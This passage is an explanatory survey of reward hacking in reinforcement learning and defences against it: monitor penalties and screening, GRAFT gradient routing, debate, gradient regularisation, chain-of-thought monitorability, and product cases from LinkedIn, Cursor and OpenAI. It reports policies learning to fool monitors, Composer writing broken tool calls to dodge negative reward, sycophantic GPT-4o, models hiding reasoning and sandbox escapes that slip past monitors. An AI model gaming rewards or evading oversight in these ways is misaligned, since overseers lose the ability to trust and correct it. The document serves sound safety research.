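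Even a 5 per cent false-positive rate means most early flags are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are hacks and the monitor catches 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900 outputs, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

### Penalising and screening

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of a flagged rollout. Screening drops the rollout from the update, so the policy learns nothing from it. Take a group of four attempts at one coding problem, with a penalty of 3.0 and, under screening, a baseline calculated from the three remaining rollouts:

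| Rollout | Reward before monitoring | GRPO advantage with penalty | GRPO advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| Hack that the monitor flags | 3.5 | −1.00 | none |
| Hack that the monitor misses | 3.5 | +1.00 | +0.71 |

Under both the penalty and screening, training reinforces the missed hack as much as the correct solution. But the penalty puts the missed hack 2 points ahead of the flagged one, compared with 0.71 under screening. The penalty therefore pushes the policy more strongly than screening does, both away from hacks the monitor can detect and towards those it can't.

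Screening can also give the policy an incentive to get its outputs discarded. On a problem the policy can't solve, an honest failure brings a penalty of 1.41, while a flagged output brings none. Something similar happened with discarded examples at Cursor, a maker of coding tools.

With ordinary penalties, most of the coding runs still ended in hacking. The policies trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the starting model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. The policies had learned to exploit errors that the monitors made from the start, and some also changed in ways that lowered the monitors' scores. Screening prevented the second kind of evasion for probes but not the first, and it had no benefit for judges.

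Wong and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalties relative to the rest of the reward. Stronger penalties left fewer runs hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but with probes they were also associated, more weakly, with more evasion. In the harshest setting, where the penalty rose with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution, 40 per cent of runs degenerated into writing only incorrect answers.

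### Random errors and the price of hacking

To find out how much accuracy matters, the team built artificial monitors by randomly flipping 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the true labels. The artificial monitors with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Because the artificial monitors' errors were random, there was no consistent pattern for the policy to exploit.

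For the 90 per cent monitor, Wong and colleagues calculate an expected reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. The task's rewards reproduce both figures. A hack earns 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for compiling, and loses 3.0 in the 90 per cent of cases when the monitor catches it. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of such attempts:

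$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8 \qquad \text{try: } 0.35 \times 3.0 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25$$

This assumes that honest attempts always compile. With monitor accuracy *a*, solve rate *s*, and a penalty of *w* times the reward for correctness, trying pays better than hacking when

$$a > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-s}{2w}$$

The table gives the accuracy a monitor needs at three solve rates. The first and last are the starting rates on the team's hardest and easiest sets of coding problems:

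| Penalty relative to the reward for correctness | Solve rate 20% | Solve rate 35% | Solve rate 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | no accuracy is enough | no accuracy is enough | no accuracy is enough |
| Equal | 90% | 83% | 76% |
| Double | 70% | 66% | 63% |

With a half-weight penalty, a hack earns 2.0 even if the monitor always catches it. An honest attempt would earn less, 1.55, assuming a solve rate of 35 per cent and no false alarms. This fits the training results, in which light penalties did not reduce hacking and the policies hacked without first learning to evade the monitor.

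By the same calculation, hacking under the 70 per cent monitor earns 1.4 and trying earns 0.65. This monitor still did as well as the real ones, but more because those held up badly than because random verdicts with 70 per cent accuracy are a good defence. The formula also leaves out GRPO's normalisation and treats accuracy as fixed, an assumption that fails with a real monitor.

Easier problems made hacking less common and delayed it, even without a monitor. On the easiest set, 60 per cent of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, against 100 per cent on the hardest, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. The formula can't explain this, since an unmonitored hack always earns more reward than trying to solve the problem. A likelier reason, suggested by Lyu and colleagues' junk answers, is that on hard problems a hack is often the only rewarded output in its group.

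### Choosing a monitor, and what it costs

Four large language models did about equally well as monitors on a fixed test, but their results differed when they were used in training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, and those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 per cent. Asking the monitors to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate late in training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

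The evasion also worked against other judges. In three runs monitored by Qwen3 235B, the monitor's accuracy dropped by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three models not used in those runs dropped by 30 to 34 per cent on the same outputs. A second judge that a developer keeps in reserve may therefore also be less accurate after training.

Probes worked better when the team trained them on the task itself, using outputs from three earlier unprotected runs. When the team repeated those runs with the same seeds and the new probe, none ended in hacking or showed signs of evasion, although few companies could afford to run everything twice in the same order. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking well, but the policies' activations shifted about as much as with the original probe.

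Based on these results, Wong and colleagues recommend choosing robust judges whose errors follow no shared pattern, and preferring larger ones. They also recommend setting thresholds low enough to catch most hacks, even though this raises more false alarms; training probes on the task where practical; screening when the monitor is a probe; and using easier training problems.

They tested much of this advice on the other two tasks. In medical chat, the improved judge lowered the rate of hacking by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance relative to unmonitored training, and the improved probe lowered it by 22.4 points with a loss of 1.2 points. On biographies, the improved judge lowered the rate by 86.2 points, whereas the simple judge had not lowered it at all. The improved probe lowered it by only 9 points. This probe had detected 68 per cent of the hacks in its training data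 but about 30 per cent of those that emerged during the run. Screening and easier problems made its results slightly worse.

No intervention in the study eliminated hacking without reducing performance. The medical judge came closest, but it reduced hacking only to about its level before training, which was above zero. All the results come from one small model that answered without any reasoning.

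### Confining what flagged rollouts teach

With both penalties and screening, undetected hacks still train the model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, a method that lets the policy learn to hack but tries to confine that learning to parameters that a developer can delete afterwards.

They freeze the original model and add two small sets of new neurons to every layer, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. For an 8-billion-parameter model the two together add about 0.7 per cent to its size. Both are active while the policy writes its rollouts. A rollout that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters, and a flagged one updates only the forget adapter:

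$$g_{\text{retain}} \propto \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell + \sum_{\text{anchor}} \nabla \ell \qquad\qquad g_{\text{forget}} \propto \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla \ell$$

Here ℓ is the GRPO loss for one rollout. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter and deploys the rest. The anchor rollouts prepare the model for this removal by also training the retain adapter on its own in each step, ideally on a separate task that has no loophole.

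The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without it, training would reinforce flagged hacks more slowly than hacks the monitor missed, so the monitor would indirectly become part of the reward.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on number puzzles, such as making 98 from 44, 19 and 35. The policy returns a solution and the code that tests it, and earns the reward if the solution passes that test. It can cheat by editing the test or by changing the problem. A coded monitor caught one kind of cheating every time and missed the others.

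Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7 per cent of its outputs. Penalising flagged outputs eliminated the kind of cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model then cheated in another way about 26 per cent of the time. The model trained with GRAFT cheated up to 38 per cent of the time with its forget adapter and 1.6 per cent of the time without it. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version that made cheating impossible. A model trained with two adapters but no routing solved a similar share of puzzles but cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so the reduction in cheating came from the routing, which determines which adapter each rollout can change.

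A developer would have had trouble noticing that the penalty had failed. Among the alternatives to GRAFT, the model that looked best on training reward and monitor flags alone had been trained with the penalty, and it cheated on 28 per cent of its outputs.

GRAFT worked here partly because the policy already earned the full reward with a flagged hack. An unflagged hack would have received the same reward and so would not have stood out in its group, which is why the undetectable hacks never emerged. Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms, in which the forget adapter makes the updates from missed hacks smaller or absorbs a larger share of those updates, but their evidence for both is limited.

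They also trained a tiny 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. In one, the policy answers questions such as the colour of a banana. A correct answer earns 1.0, and each of four filler words earns an extra 0.1, much as "remote" earned a bonus in the search example. The monitor recognises only three of the words. With a penalty, the policy learned to use the fourth consistently. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested. It kept an advantage over penalties even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise, though task performance was often worse.

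The result can depend on which hacks the monitor catches. When the team swapped the words that the monitor recognised in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60 per cent of the time. GRAFT also fails if the policy starts hacking every time, because no honest solutions are left to reinforce. This happened in one version of a sorting task, where a penalty did slightly better than GRAFT.

In one test, the team trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions with supervised fine-tuning. Half of the sessions contained hacking, and the team labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated on roughly 30 per cent. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring such an instruction isn't always desirable. Without that prompt, the models trained with most methods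 rarely cheated, so the comparison was not very informative. Each method had only one training run.

The reinforcement-learning tests of GRAFT used simple rules with known blind spots as monitors, and the team chose tasks on which penalties fail. Nobody has yet shown that GRAFT works with a language model as the monitor, which an RLAIF developer would probably use.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

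Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and a monitor that reads this reasoning as well as the answer can detect a plan to cheat that isn't evident from the answer alone. However, penalizing a model based on such a monitor is risky. Wong and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI research in which these penalties failed to suppress hacking and made the written reasoning less revealing.

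The reasoning may also become less informative without any such pressure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

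One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also work out an exploit without leaving any trace in the text.

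Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it unprompted.

A monitor that sees a model's actions but not its reasoning can miss escapes. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45 per cent of the escape attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting such a monitor, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off and excluded the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex operations.

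In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and co-authors at OpenAI (2026) found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase its control over what it writes. They call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. A monitor that works on one model may therefore need retesting on the next, even if no model is trained against that monitor.

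### Debate training

In an experiment on competition-style mathematics, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind helped the training judge rather than adding a monitor. The plain RLAIF policy had learned to fool its judge. In the debate version, a critic read each solution and argued against it before the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The same model acted as solver and critic with different prompts, and neither the judge nor the opposing debater saw its private reasoning.

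The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. When the solver finds a new way to fool the judge, the critic has an incentive to expose it. The policy was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the known answers:

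$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{A_c R_w - A_w R_c}{\sqrt{(A_c + A_w)(R_c + R_w)(A_c + R_c)(A_w + R_w)}}$$

*A* is the number of solutions the judge accepts and *R* is the number it rejects. The subscripts *c* and *w* mark correct and wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all. If it also accepts 9 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.79. If the policy learns to write more convincing mistakes and the judge accepts 27 of them, its MCC falls to 0.27, although it still classifies 73 of the 100 solutions correctly.

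Under plain RLAIF, the judge's MCC declined steadily. Under debate it remained stable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems stayed near its peak instead of dropping. The peak itself was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for plain RLAIF and 77.3 for a policy rewarded according to the known answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

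A two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest. Keeping accuracy at its peak matters more for a company without known answers to check against, because it can't tell when to stop a run before accuracy falls.

The comparison has weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They pooled three plain runs, which differed only in their seed, and four debate runs with slightly different settings, and had only one run with known answers. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could delay hacking by itself, and no plain run used the lower learning rate to test its effect alone.

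Debate also needed a word limit for the critic. In early trials without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced with a penalty, kept the game balanced but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such limit, the critic will by default learn to fool the judge. In a similar experiment that they cite, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge.

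Instructing the critic to be honest had little lasting effect. When prompted to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely did later, because objecting earned more reward. Its useful objections pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims. Others were quibbles about wording, which sometimes gained a vote or two but seldom a majority.

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Plain RLAIF now failed sooner, debate worked better, and debate with a rebuttal from the solver worked best. The policy trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary judge and a single critique. Adding a rebuttal had not improved results with the ordinary judge.

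Variants that needed less compute did not work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness. Critics with fixed weights did no better than plain RLAIF, so the critic apparently has to keep learning as the solver does. In mathematics a critic can point to a definite error, but advice and summaries may have no agreed answer, and it is unclear whether the judge could then tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

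### Gradient regularisation

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point, whether the judge is reliable there or not. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace it with a cost on the steepness of the reward:

$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

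*J* is the average reward from the judge, φ is the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇*J* measures how sharply the reward changes when the weights change slightly. The penalty steers training towards flat regions and away from narrow peaks, where a slight change in the weights would lose much of the reward.

Narrow peaks are suspicious because true quality seldom changes abruptly. If a judge gives full marks to a wrong answer only when it ends in a particular string of brackets, removing one bracket costs the whole bonus but makes the answer no worse. Suppose that true quality differs by at most *Lδ* between two outputs within a distance δ of each other. If the judge's rewards for them differ by more than some larger amount *K*, at least one reward is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs set a minimum for the proxy's excess error at predicting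 preferences:

$$\text{excess error} \ge 2\left[\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\right]^2 P$$

Here *P* is the probability that two outputs from the policy form such a pair, and σ is the logistic function. The argument that flat regions of the weights lead to a small *P* assumes that the policy chooses points in a continuous space. A language model doesn't do this, so for text the evidence comes from experiments.

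In one of these, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters judged answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5, with the correct answer in its prompt. The table shows accuracy after training, measured against the known answers. The last two columns come from policies that a coded check rewarded instead:

| | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Coded check, 0.5B policy | Coded check, 1.5B policy |
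|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without any restraint, the larger policy lost almost all of its ability while it learned to score well with a judge that had the answers. Gradient regularisation did best in every column. Even so, a coded check with no restraint beat the judge with gradient regularisation at both sizes, so the method reduced the harm from a bad judge but did not remove it. The team repeated only the smaller policy's runs, three times each.

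On general instructions, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate to 59.2 per cent, compared with 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with no restraint. GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences behind the reward and graded the result, so the validation was not independent.

The extra computation is small. In one setup, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds. The size of the gradient rose when hacking began in the unrestrained run, so it might also serve as a warning that takes little computation.

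A related method keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets its reference model to the current policy. In theory, if each round reaches its optimum, this only loosens the penalty. Each round multiplies an output's weight by *e* to the power *r*/β, so *i* rounds are equivalent to training with a penalty of β/*i*. In a summarisation test, however, no fixed β matched the resetting method. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatter regions that training finds between resets.

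Some errors change the reward gradually rather than forming a narrow peak. A judge that prefers long answers, for example, scores a slightly shorter answer only slightly lower, and its reward can be flat across excessively long answers. Ackermann and colleagues saw no flat but wrong optimum in their runs, but they warn that one could exist and that the size of the gradient would then be falsely reassuring. MiniMax's monitoring of length addressed the kind of error that this method might miss.

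### Comparing the assumptions

Each of these defences relies on something different about the monitor or the judge, and a developer can check much of it before an expensive run:

| Defence | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The monitor stays accurate as the policy changes, and hacking earns less than trying | Work out both expected rewards, then relabel outputs from a short trial run |
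| Screening | The hacks that the monitor misses are rare and stay rare | Search the unflagged outputs by hand |
| GRAFT | Removing what flagged hacks taught also removes the missed ones | Hide one known kind of hack from the monitor and see whether it disappears |
| Debate | The judge can recognise a valid objection, and the critic can't win by style alone | Measure MCC with and without critiques on problems with known answers |
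| Gradient regularisation | The judge's errors are narrow peaks | Make small edits to overrated outputs and grade them again |

A penalty needs the most reliable monitor, because it rewards the policy for finding exploits that the monitor misses. It is still a sensible choice when the monitor is a rule that no output can fool, such as a ban on a particular string. GRAFT can work with a monitor that misses many exploits, provided that the ones it catches resemble the ones it misses. Debate and gradient regularisation need no monitor, which makes them more attractive when nobody can describe the exploit in advance.

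Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors combine the methods, using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. The developer could reasonably use coded checks for penalties and language-model judges for routing, since the judges are the monitors a policy learns to fool.

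## What live products have shown

The experiments on monitors used small models and loopholes that the researchers already knew about. Live products have real users and faults that nobody planted, but companies publish less about them, either as results of randomised tests or as post-mortems. In a randomised test, or A/B test, the company assigns users at random to an old or a new version and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference can be attributed to the new version. In a post-mortem, the company explains what went wrong after a failure. It can sometimes trace the fault to a particular reward, but it usually has no comparison group, and it chooses what to disclose.

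LinkedIn, Cursor and OpenAI have published evidence of this kind. In none of their four cases did the reward demonstrably come from an AI judge alone:

| Product | Source of the reward | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's member summaries | An AI model's predictions, compared with members' logged actions, plus rules on length and format | Randomised test |
| Cursor's coding model, Composer | Users' responses | Randomised test and an account of two exploits |
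| ChatGPT's GPT-4o update of April 2025 | An undisclosed mix, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Randomised test, then a post-mortem |
| ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality | A reward for playful style, from an undisclosed source | Post-mortem |

### LinkedIn's summaries in live ranking

LinkedIn's test comes closest to a live trial of judge-trained output. Arora and colleagues used a policy to write summaries of members that would help a larger model predict their responses to job postings. They then gave these summaries to the model that ranks results in LinkedIn's job search. In a two-week randomised test against a ranker with handcrafted features, clicks per result shown rose by 1.48 per cent and job applications by 1.2 per cent. Members also dismissed 1.8 per cent fewer jobs for each one they applied to. All three changes were statistically significant, though the paper gives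 no error bars.

The test is a fairly independent check. The summaries go to the ranking model, not to members, so the policy can't raise these figures by flattering anyone. A summary that merely exploited errors in the training judge would also have no obvious way to increase job applications.

The live test doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the new ranker read text instead of handcrafted features, and a trained policy had written that text. Arora and colleagues separated these two changes offline by measuring how often LinkedIn's prediction model scored a job the member had clicked above one the member had not. The figure was 74.3 per cent both with handcrafted features and with summaries from a model they had prompted but not trained with reinforcement learning. It was 76.9 per cent with summaries from the best trained policy. Reinforcement learning therefore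 probably produced the live gain too, but confirming this would have required a third group of users, with summaries from the model that was only prompted.

Getting to a usable policy took more than the ban on extra paragraphs. Without a length limit, the summaries grew so quickly that the team stopped the run early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but didn't end it. The team then subtracted a penalty for every summary longer than 150 tokens:

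$$0.00001 \times (\text{length} - 150)^2$$

In the simplest version of the reward, a correct prediction earned 1. The length penalty was 0.1 for a 250-token summary and 0.9 for a 450-token one. Summaries settled at around 150 tokens.

Another version of the reward depended on how confident the larger model was:

$$R = (2y-1)\,\log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}, \qquad -4 \le R \le 6$$

Here *y* is 1 if the member applied for the job and 0 otherwise, and the probabilities come from the larger model. The policy began to write what amounts to advocacy. One summary said the member was highly relevant to any job in three broad fields and called those jobs the member's top priority. GPT-o1 checked the summaries against the members' data and rated them 84.7 per cent accurate, compared with 89.5 per cent for summaries produced with the simpler reward.

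Arora and colleagues think the policy had learned to focus on whatever made the larger model most confident. The limits on the reward probably made this worse. Half of the training examples were applications. If a summary makes the model predict that the member will apply for anything, with log-odds of 6, the policy earns 6 on those examples and loses only 4 on the rest, an average of +1. A summary that leaves the prediction at even odds earns 0. The policy could therefore gain by making the model overconfident, even when the summary contained no useful information.

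### Cursor's training on user responses

For part of Composer's training, Cursor used the responses of real users instead of a judge. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulated environment can copy a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer.

Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version of its model, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version on a set of benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation.

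In randomised tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or error bars. The three changes may also be connected, since people who wait less may complain less, even if the code is no better.

A larger concern is that these measures closely resemble the reward. Cursor uses users' responses both to train its model and to judge the result, much as a developer might train and test with the same AI judge. A policy that exploits a quirk in the measure would then score well in both training and evaluation. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 95 per cent of edits for them survive, while only half of the edits for the other 20 do. Overall, 86 per cent of edits survive. If the model stops attempting the hard requests,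 the figure rises to 95 per cent, even though users get less help.

Composer did learn to avoid hard requests, in two ways. One was to write broken tool calls. The model has to write a tool call in a fixed format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. A discarded example could never bring a negative reward, so Composer learned to write a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, an attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the behaviour. Screening out flagged rollouts can create the same incentive.

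Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so a good reward should favour them up to a point and discourage them beyond it. Because of a quirk, Cursor's reward never began to discourage them, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

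Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but more likely to be caught, because real users object to behavior that a benchmark would let through. If the reward captures what users want, they write, raising it by definition gives a better model. The needless questions show why that condition matters. Users presumably found them annoying, but the reward didn't reflect this strongly enough to stop the habit, which was exposed by a simple count of edits.

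Releasing so often also makes small losses easy to miss. At one release every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 versions a week. If each were 0.1 per cent worse than the last, a difference too small for most benchmarks to detect, the model would be about 3.3 per cent worse after a week. Comparing each new version with one from several weeks earlier, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

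### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

User feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour when everything works as designed. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

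OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch the update. Offline evaluations, especially those of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. The hands-on testing never explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive signals, despite the testers' impression, and later described this as "the wrong call".

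OpenAI's A/B test could not establish whether the update was an improvement, because it partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a reward. If the new model encourages a rash decision in one conversation in a thousand and the grateful user clicks the thumbs-up, training reinforces the response and the A/B test counts it as an improvement. Including more users would have made the result more precise but would not have removed this bias.

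Users may also enjoy a model's agreement during an A/B test but regret it after the test ends. In its first statement, reprinted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added sycophancy to its launch tests and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

### Why a bundled release hides its causes

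OpenAI has not established that the ratings caused the problem. The update combined several candidate improvements, including in the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A small example shows how several changes can each pass a test and still fail together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.5 more than an agreeable one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.2 towards the agreeable answer:

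| Changes in the release | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| None | +0.5 |
| Any one | +0.3 |
| Any two | +0.1 |
| All three | −0.1 |

Training still favours candour with one or two of the changes, but it favours agreement with all three. An A/B test of the complete release against the old version measures only their combined effect, so a benefit from fresher data might hide a loss from another change.

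Testing every combination would identify such interactions, but it takes eight versions of the model for three changes and 1,024 for ten. Training the full bundle and then leaving out one change at a time takes only 11 versions for ten changes, but it may not identify a single cause. In the example, leaving out any one of the three changes restores the candid answer's lead. A developer would still learn that the margin was small and that dropping one change would be enough.

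Better measurements during training could reduce the number of versions needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more common. It appeared only in December 2026, and none of these product investigations used it.

### The goblin audit

OpenAI had more success in tracing a more trivial fault, ChatGPT's overuse of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the two words several times in its answers asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increase did not look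 alarming, and no evaluation score had dropped. But the overuse became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The next clue came from comparing groups of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. It produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many as in the rest of ChatGPT:

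$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

The instructions alone might have explained this, since a playful model may well mention goblins. To find out whether training had made it worse, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. It then looked at how each reward had scored them. Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might lead to both more goblins and higher scores.

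The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that could produce this percentage is 21, with creature outputs scoring higher in 16. If either result were equally likely in each dataset, creature outputs would score higher in at least 16 of the 21 only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

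The comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would test whether the word itself raised the score. The distinction matters less for stopping the habit, because training makes everything in a rewarded answer more likely, including the word "goblin".

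OpenAI also doesn't say what produced this reward. A simple program could hardly score playfulness, so a model probably did. That model could have been a prompted judge or a reward model trained on human preferences.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. One set of weights produces all of ChatGPT's personalities, so an update that makes a word more likely in one context can do so in others. If the update raises a rare word's log-odds by the same amount in every context, the word's frequency will rise by about the same factor in each. For example, mentions might rise from 1 to 3 per cent of answers with the instructions, and from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent without them.

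The habit then spread through reused data. Developers often use good outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. In Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention them. A developer who corrects a reward therefore also has to search for its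 effects in any data that earlier models wrote.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A habit like this can spread even if the model has learned nothing about how its answers are scored. A capable model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model may skip difficult tests out of habit without taking the grader into account, and a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

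Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that aims to satisfy the grader often acts like one that aims to do what the developer intended. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader. Their laboratory experiment is not evidence from live use, but some of the models were snapshots, without safety training, from a training run for OpenAI's o3.

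They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's, the preferences are reversed. Each copy read about 20 million tokens of such text, which described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

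$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants } f) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

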